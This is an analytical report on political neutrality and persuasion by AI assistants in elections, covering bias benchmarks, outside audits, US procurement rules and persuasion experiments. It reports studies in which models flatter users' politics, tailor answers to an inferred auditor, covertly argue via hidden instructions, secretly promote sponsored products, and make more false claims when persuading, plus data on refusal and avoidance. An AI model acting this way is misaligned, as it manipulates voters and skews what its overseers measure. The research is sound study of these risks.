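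Take the ballot measure on a sales tax for a bus line. Suppose most residents think the tax would cost a household about $300 a year, but the county estimates $60. An assistant gives the county's estimate and each campaign's best argument to everyone who asks. Its maker doesn't care whether the county gets a bus line, and supporters and opponents receive the same answer, so the assistant is neutral in intent and in treatment. But some residents who opposed the tax because of its cost will now vote for it, so the answer has helped the yes campaign.

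The assistant could avoid this effect only by withholding the estimate. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) considers a developer who tries to train a model to have no effect on opinion by measuring how conversations change people's voting intentions and adjusting the model until the change disappears. The model would discourage every change of mind, including those with good reasons behind them, and might hide facts or lie to do so. Stray therefore doesn't treat a shift in opinion as proof of bias, because it matters whether people moved in response to better arguments or because the assistant left something out.

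Neutral intent is a more sensible goal, but outsiders can't observe it. Perhaps nobody intended the Dutch chatbots to neglect the Christian Democrats, but that party's voters still got worse advice. Most tests of neutrality therefore measure treatment.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no assistant can be completely neutral. They reason that moderate views are also a political position, so there is no neutral point between left and right. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which favour some viewpoints over others. Nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because intentions are hidden and consequences are uncertain. Training can also introduce a slant, and even a model that is balanced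 on average can give one user a slanted reply.

The argument about moderate views applies to an assistant that recommends a compromise on the bus line, but not to one that only sets out both campaigns' arguments. Hidden intentions make it hard to verify that an assistant is neutral, but they do not make neutrality impossible. The argument about silence is harder to answer, because refusing to discuss the tax helps the campaign that can afford more leaflets.

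Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the assistants on the market. The bus-line examples are invented.

| Technique | A resident asks about the bus-line tax | Main drawback |
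|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The resident learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives the date of the vote and ignores the merits | The resident may be confused or annoyed |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Answers get long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | A labelled slant can still persuade |
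| Uniform neutrality | It gives everyone the same answer | It ignores whether this resident takes the bus |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the resident's own politics | It reinforces what the resident already thinks |
| System transparency | Its maker publishes its known leanings | Publishing a bias does not remove it |
| Neutrality through diversity | The resident picks from assistants with different leanings | Few makers disclose those leanings |

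Fisher and colleagues rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the control it gives the user. None does well on all five, though uniform neutrality falls short only on control. It is doubtful that reflective neutrality belongs on the list. An assistant that tells supporters the tax is wise and opponents that it is foolish gives each user what they want, which is hard to distinguish from sycophancy.

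People may also object that neutrality is undesirable even where it is achievable. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that many users prefer a model that shares their opinions, and that American companies have a free-speech right to build one. Treating each side equally can also make an answer worse if one side's sources are less reliable.

Stray offers a testable definition of neutrality. Researchers would ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. Among the answers that both sides approve of equally, they would then choose the one with the highest approval. Suppose one account of the bus-line tax satisfies 85% of supporters and 50% of opponents, a second satisfies 70% of each, and a third satisfies 45% of each. Researchers following Stray's rule would choose the second. An advantage of this method is that the people in the dispute do the judging,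 but somebody still has to decide who the sides are. For example, residents who object to all sales taxes might approve of none of the three accounts.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of equal treatment. Each test item is a pair of requests for the same task from opposite political sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, and the tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence. The model answers both requests, and a second language model grades the two answers together.

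The main measure is even-handedness, which means that answers for each side have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

In a November 2025 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models had a system prompt that told them to be even-handed. GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, so the comparison was not quite fair to it, although Gemini also ran without one and scored highest.

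Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as grader, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% among human graders in a similar exercise. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

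Scores have since risen. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Their *System Card* (2026) gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came mainly from humorous stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user.

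Across 1,350 pairs, this amounts to about 23 uneven pairs instead of 69. The score does not show which side got the worse answers in those 23, so a small consistent slant would look the same as random variation.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each answer separately against a standard of objectivity. The company wrote roughly 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics. Each set ranges from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one, with milder and neutral questions in between. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins, "Our country is being invaded".

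GPT-5 thinking, one of the company's own models, then grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes;
- echoing and amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user did not ask for a one-sided answer;
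- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced more, especially liberal ones. The usual faults were stating personal opinions, covering only one side and amplifying the user's slant.

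OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, including recipes and code, and OpenAI does not say how many were about politics. Up to 1% of political answers could be biased if one response in a hundred was political, and up to 10% if only one in a thousand was. OpenAI's announcement for the 2026 elections refers to this evaluation but gives no newer score.

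Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that the contents of OpenAI's paper do not match its language about objectivity. Much of the test is about whether ChatGPT goes along with the user. This is useful to know, and Anthropic's main measure can miss it. A model that eagerly agreed with both liberals and conservatives could score well for even-handedness but badly on OpenAI's scale, while one that stayed calm with everyone but wrote better essays for one party could score well on OpenAI's scale but badly for even-handedness.

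### What outside tests find

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test whose results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. The Post used more than two dozen questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed to resemble what people ask chatbots. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly all of its answers, and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini offered both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok, which has a conservative reputation, cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average. The Post tested the underlying models, possibly without ChatGPT's usual instructions, but that alone would hardly explain so large a gap.

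In a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in how popular models discussed contentious topics (Harrison, 2025). Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Of all these tests, this one comes closest to Stray's proposal, because people from both parties did the judging.

An assistant's political slant also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models multiple-choice questions from three political questionnaires. Many of the questions came from Pew surveys, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 most partisan Pew questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70% to 77% of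 the time. That figure fell to between 14% and 43% when the researchers added a phrase saying that the person asking was a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the phrase described a progressive Democrat.

The researchers then asked the models to guess which answer the person wanted. When the person's identity wasn't given, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. Part of the left lean that audits find may therefore be sycophancy towards the kind of person who runs audits. Törnberg and Schimmel still consider the lean real, but a voter who mentions being conservative may never see it.

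By the main measure, the models' answers shifted eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. But a model that already gives the answer Democrats favor on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left, so this difference does not show that the models flatter conservatives more.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the six models, and it had scored 94% on Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible, because a model can pick the Democratic answer when it has to choose and still write equally good essays for both parties. The essays are the better guide to how a model will help someone write a letter. The multiple-choice answers may be more useful to someone who wants its opinion on the tax, although few people put survey questions to an assistant.

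Small changes to a test can also change its result. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight openly available models with the Political Compass Test, a quiz that places people on economic and social scales, using 14 languages and hundreds of configurations. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all significantly affected their scores. A single run of the quiz in English is therefore weak evidence of a model's politics.

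### What the scores leave out

Neither company's test measures whether an answer is true. Two equally detailed letters with equally false statistics would count as even-handed, and factual error is not among the five faults OpenAI tests for.

OpenAI also left web search out of its evaluation, although assistants now take much of their election material from the web. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited 168 election answers and found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that looks like a local newspaper. Only one answer included a note that a cited site was partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it gains from such findings, but an answer can be balanced in tone and still cite partisan sources.

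The choice of topics also affects the scores. Anthropic weights its 150 topics equally, with about nine pairs each, so a model badly slanted on immigration alone would lose less than one percentage point, even in a year when the campaign was mostly about immigration. Anthropic's test also stops after one short request and one answer, whereas Adam Johnson's session about his ballot lasted hours. A slant could build up over a conversation that long as the assistant adapts to the user.

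Both companies concentrated on American politics. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but that finding them requires knowledge of local disputes. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test done before Sweden's election. Researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 Swedish issues and compared the resulting 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's differed from the other models' on migration, crime and gender.

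The political center in Sweden is different from the center in Texas, so a model that gave the same opinion on public healthcare in both places could look centrist in Sweden and left-wing in Texas.

Some political biases don't fall along left-right lines, so comparing how an assistant treats Democrats and Republicans would not detect them. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports one example. This bias may come from the training text, since journalists in democracies can criticise their leaders freely. Criticising all leaders equally would be a poor remedy, however, because some deserve more criticism than others.

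### When one side is wrong

Treating two sides alike when the evidence strongly favours one of them is called false balance, and it misleads people. If an assistant gave a refuted claim that an election was stolen as much space as the claim that it was not, it would make the refuted claim look like an open question.

Most political questions have both settled and unsettled parts. The bus-line measure sets the new tax rate, so anyone who gives a different rate is wrong. How many people will ride the bus is a forecast, and experts may disagree about it within limits. Whether shoppers should pay for a service that many of them won't use is a question of values, which evidence can't settle. A good answer states the rate as a fact, gives the range of forecasts with their sources, and presents the arguments about fairness without choosing between them. Similarly, the evidence that human activity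 causes climate change is overwhelming, but it doesn't settle who should pay to reduce it.

Too much caution can also produce false balance. In early 2025, Fisher and colleagues asked four models questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and treated a direct answer as the right response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a range of viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. That model is long out of date, and the researchers describe their choice of the right response as subjective. Some governments dispute rights in the declaration, so treating those rights as settled was a political judgement, though one most people would share.

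In practice, the companies decide which questions are settled. OpenAI marks a model down for one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants Claude to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Neither phrase includes a way to identify those cases. A language model applies the rule during grading, and it may reproduce the assumptions in its training text.

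Election offices and courts can settle a deadline or a certified result, and scientific reviews can establish what the research supports, but none of them can settle a question of values. Public disagreement alone should not reopen a factual question, because then any well-funded campaign could make a fact controversial by denying it. But authorities make mistakes and rules change, as Pennsylvania's did when a court ruled on undated ballot envelopes. So an assistant that calls something settled should say who settled it, when, and on what evidence.

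Stray's test can fail here, because people who believe a false claim may disapprove of any answer that corrects it. Its wording helps a little, since the standard is whether the answer fairly includes a perspective. An answer can explain why people distrust an election result before showing why the result stands. If doubters still disapprove, accuracy should come first.

### The US government's definition

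On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order that limits which language models federal agencies may buy. According to the summary in ETO AGORA's database of AI policies, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), the models must follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs. The order allows for technical limits and for exceptions in national security systems.

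*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on how to apply the order. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political bias* reports that companies seeking contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The guidance exempts some models, such as those a contractor uses only incidentally for administration.

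The order bans intentional bias, so it defines neutrality by intent, which is the hardest kind for outsiders to verify. The disclosure rule is more practical because it calls for evidence of what a model does.

The case for the order starts from the government's role as a customer. Federal agencies serve people of every party and spend public money, so they may reasonably ask for products that do not take sides. The order (Federal Register, 2025) says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also gives an example of plainly unequal treatment, a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. Anyone who wants assistants to treat people alike should count that as a fault, whatever they think of the president.

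The case against the order is that the government has a political interest in what counts as bias. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump made that interest clear at the signing, when he denounced "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. He also urged all American companies to join in, which goes well beyond purchasing. A company that sells similar models to agencies and to the public may well adjust both. A future president could use the same wording against conservative answers by calling them "biased". The ban on encoding ideological judgements is also hard to apply to a company that trains its model to treat all sides equally, since Fisher and colleagues would call that an ideological judgement too.

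Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a problem because a vendor can pick the test that suits it, as the gap between OpenAI's estimate and the Post's results shows. Agencies could instead set the questions themselves, keep some secret, and have people from both parties grade the answers.

Some Democrats feared that the order would push AI to the right. Eleven months after the signing, the Post found that the models cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. This finding doesn't show whether the models had shifted, because there are no results from the same test before July 2025.

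## How much do assistants change opinions, knowledge and turnout?

A slanted answer about the bus-line tax matters only if it changes what residents think or do. In most experiments on this question, researchers instruct a model to persuade people and then measure how far their opinions move. This works well for measuring how persuasive a model can be, but few people use an assistant because they want it to argue with them.

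### Models with orders to persuade

In December 2025 *Nature* published experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. During a national election campaign in each country, participants talked to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. The American trial had more than 2,000 participants. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Someone who had rated her at 20 would then rate her at about 24, and would probably still vote for Donald Trump.

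Opinions on a ballot measure moved much further. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports a shift of nearly 15 points among people who had been sceptical of it. Voters tend to know less about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate, so the bus-line tax is probably closer to this case. The chatbots were less than half as persuasive when they could not use facts. About a third of the effect remained when Lin's team contacted participants again weeks later.

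Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in *Science* the same month. They collected 76,977 responses from about 42,000 UK adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points.

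The models followed one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

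Tailoring the argument to the listener added only about 0.4 points, and no method of tailoring added as much as one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier American study, also found no clear gain from tailoring. OpenAI bans targeted persuasion but still lets ChatGPT make the general case for a candidate, and a general case full of facts is nearly as persuasive as a tailored one. The ban still has a purpose, because playing on someone's insecurities is wrong even if it persuades no better.

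### More persuasive and less accurate

Raters judged 81% of the models' claims in the Science study to be accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and 78% were accurate under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

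The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended on the number of claims, and a model that has to produce 25 in a few minutes presumably runs out of accurate ones.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers, points out that the chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions. Nature Asia reports that this happened in Lin's experiments even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the truth.

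Instructions to be accurate can still help a lot. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the misleading version as more informative. Telling the model to give only accurate information sharply reduced the misleading effect, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory.

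### Against human experts

An effect of ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a good human persuader can do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants discussed a British policy question by text with either an AI model or a person who could win up to £1,000. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

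| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of issues and eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
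| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, partly against the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. No individual human persuader did better than the AI's average.

The AI won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage might therefore be smaller in a spoken conversation, though matching some of the best debaters in the world is still a large effect.

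Campaigns mostly use advertisements, and the evidence on whether chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements has changed within a year. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

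### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same kind of chatbot without the hidden instruction. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

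Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it far more, by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The small covert effect reflects how often the chatbot had a chance to argue as well as how well it argued. Economic policy seldom comes up when someone asks for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. Even when people bring politics to an assistant, they mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking up information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of what users wrote in political conversations. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument.

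That is reassuring about people who never raise the subject, but less so about voters like Mia Taylor, who asked Claude whom to vote for. A shopping experiment is closer to her situation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, and the chatbots promoted those. Persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled how often people picked a sponsored book.

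Both experiments hid the persuasion, so secrecy can't explain why one effect was tiny and the other large. The book buyers came to the chatbot to make the same decision it was meant to influence, and most probably had no firm preference. A voter who asks about a school board race is in much the same position, but one who asks about the presidency usually has a favourite already and has heard from both campaigns for months.

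### Influence that nobody intended

An assistant can also change people's opinions when its maker isn't trying to. The best evidence comes from a British trial in which Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either an ordinary chatbot or a search engine. Afterwards, participants agreed somewhat more with progressive statements on the topics they had researched, and less with conservative ones. The gap between the two widened by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, with almost no difference between chatbot and search engine users.

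The trial doesn't show why people's views shifted. The facts they found may have supported progressive views on those topics, or both the chatbots and the web pages may have had a slant. Either way, switching from Google to a chatbot of that generation would not have moved a voter further to the left. The trial used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model, which newer models have since replaced.

Ordinary advice can also change what people do without teaching them much. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil gave some of about 4,000 Americans up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026). The assistant generally recommended spending less, and this changed how participants' inflation expectations affected their spending. Their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. The study covered household finances rather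 than politics, but a voter could just as easily follow an assistant's suggestion about the school board without learning much about the candidates.

### What people learn

In the British trial, participants believed more true statements and fewer false ones after researching a topic. The gap between their belief in true and false statements widened by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Chatbots and search engines produced nearly the same improvement, but chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on their research, compared with 20 for search engine users.

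Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots inform people as well as search does. The data fit that conclusion but don't quite establish it. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 points as negligible, but the plausible range for the actual difference was wider, from 0.09 points in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots. Chatbots could therefore still have an advantage of up to half the size of the learning effect, or a smaller disadvantage.

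In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to be either persuasive or sycophantic. Participants learned as much as those who used the ordinary version. This doesn't necessarily contradict the persuasion experiments, because the trial measured something else. Its questions were mainly about facts, and the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so half the time it argued for the user's own side. The trial also compared people who had all discussed the same subject with an AI, whereas the persuasion experiments used a comparison group that had not discussed the subject at all.

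In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute, which ran these trials, says worries about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". It acknowledges that its evidence covers only one country, one election, a handful of models and short sessions. Participants researched well-documented national topics, so the result is weak evidence of how accurately chatbots answer questions about Arizona's new deadline for fixing a signature.

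Studies that ask people whether they learned something are much weaker evidence. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot for comparing parties mostly agreed that they now understood the political landscape better (median 5 out of 7). But in the comparison with human experts, feeling that one had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's suspicion that their conversation partner had made things up.

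### Signing, giving and voting

Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act on it are different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In total, 14,779 people took part.

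Different versions of the chatbot were best at changing opinions and at collecting signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised the signature rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

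The results for donations were similar. In the last of the experiments with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

There is no good evidence on whether assistants raise turnout, because no published randomised trial of an AI assistant seems to have measured registration or voting. Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, which can be done on the spot in a minute. A voter has to remember the date, find the polling place and perhaps queue. The petition results suggest that an assistant might get some people who already want to vote to do so, but the size of any such effect is a guess.

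The closest thing to turnout data is a survey question from the 2024 British election. Luettgau and colleagues asked people who had used chatbots for political information whether this had influenced their intention to vote. About 60% said it had not, about 32% said it had encouraged them and about 8% that it had discouraged them. People who look up politics before an election are likely to vote anyway, and they may not know what influenced them.

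Researchers could run a proper trial in the United States, where public records show who voted, though not for whom. They could give a random half of a large group an assistant that helps with registration and voting plans, then check the records after the election. If the assistant raised turnout from 50% to 51%, the trial would need roughly 39,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

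### Why elections may be different

The persuasion experiments paid people for their attention. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a co-author of the Science study, says that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, and that getting them to engage is hard. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns tried to engage voters in the 2026 midterms by using AI to exchange text messages with them, sometimes to persuade them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, AI would save a campaign some money but would not enable it to win over everyone.

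Most of the effect also wears off. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the study that tested human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The effect of a conversation months before an election would therefore mostly fade before people vote, but the effect of one the night before would hardly fade at all.

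People who sign up for a study may differ from those who ask an assistant about politics on their own, and it isn't obvious which group is easier to persuade. Someone who asks an assistant for advice is more likely to be undecided and willing to listen, but may also be more interested in politics and harder to mislead.

Participants also usually heard only one side, whereas in a campaign the other side responds. When Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims a model had made in support of a conspiracy theory, the effect reversed. If both parties send equally good chatbots to the same voters, much of the persuasion should cancel out. A slant in a popular assistant would not be offset in this way unless its users happened to consult a second assistant.

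People are also harder to persuade when they know that someone wants to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot was less persuasive when a card disclosed its persuasive intent before the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a short general warning. Merely labelling text as machine-written has not been found to help. But warnings also weaken good arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists with people who disagreed with it, and the strongest warning about political bias cut the persuasive effect by 28%.

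Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in experiments, there should be signs of it by now, and there are none. The obstacles above make that plausible, but the absence of signs is only moderate evidence because outsiders can't see private conversations and a shift of half a percentage point is hard to detect in an election result.

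By mid-October 2026, about 3% of US adults had asked a chatbot for suggestions on how to choose a candidate. If every assistant leaned the same way and moved 21 in every 100 of those people, as the open conversation about economic policy did, the shift would be roughly 0.6% of adults. Views of well-known candidates move much less, so the shift in a presidential race would be far smaller. It could still decide a very close race, and it would grow as more people ask.

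### An assistant that only answers

These results give little reason to worry about an assistant that answers a question about the registration deadline and adds nothing else. For someone who wants to understand immigration policy, an assistant is probably about as informative as a web search and no more likely to change their politics.

The influence grows when a user asks for a judgement. Suppose a resident asks whether the bus-line tax is a good idea, and the assistant replies with twelve facts in favour and three against. Even if the reply sounds calm, it will tend to produce a yes vote, because the number of claims is the best predictor of persuasion. To leave the decision to the resident, the assistant should therefore watch how many claims it makes for each side as well as its tone. If the evidence is lopsided, the assistant can say so and explain why.

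Shorter answers would also help somewhat. Cutting the AI's messages to the length of human ones reduced their effect by about four points but didn't eliminate it. Accuracy matters more, because users can't be relied on to notice false claims. The assistant should leave out any claim it can't support, even if that makes the answer less impressive.

Assistants need to be most careful with races that the voter knows nothing about. The voter has no favourite, hears little from the candidates and may act on the reply within minutes, so even an unintended slant could decide how they vote.

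## Should an assistant encourage people to take part?

A resident asks when voter registration closes. The assistant gives the date, then adds, "It only takes five minutes, and I hope you'll vote." Many people would find the extra sentence harmless, and some would say the resident hadn't asked for it. Wanting people to vote is probably the mildest political aim an assistant could have, but the user did not raise it.

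### Three positions

Restraint means that the assistant answers the question and leaves the user to decide whether to vote, march or stay home. Anthropic similarly wants Claude's answers to help people "reach their own conclusions", and OpenAI wants people to "participate freely in elections and make their own decisions". A restrained assistant can still write a leaflet urging students to vote, but only if the user asks for one.

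Supporters of nonpartisan encouragement want more people to vote, whichever side they favour. Luis Lozada of the nonprofit Democracy Works talks about giving people the guidance they need "to vote in every election, every time". Before the midterms, Democracy Works argued that a vote matters even if the voter's candidate loses, because voting makes democracy more representative and holds officials accountable. An assistant that took this approach would mention the deadline without being asked and help with obstacles such as a missing document.

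The most ambitious position is that assistants should actively support democracy. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to make it easier for people to join public discussion, "augmenting rather than substituting active citizenship". *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) starts from the view that schools, workplaces and civic organisations still function but no longer help people build collective power. It proposes building the roles and responsibilities of democratic institutions into how models represent the world. With such a model, the parent worried about the library branch might learn who controls its budget and when the commissioners next hear from the public.

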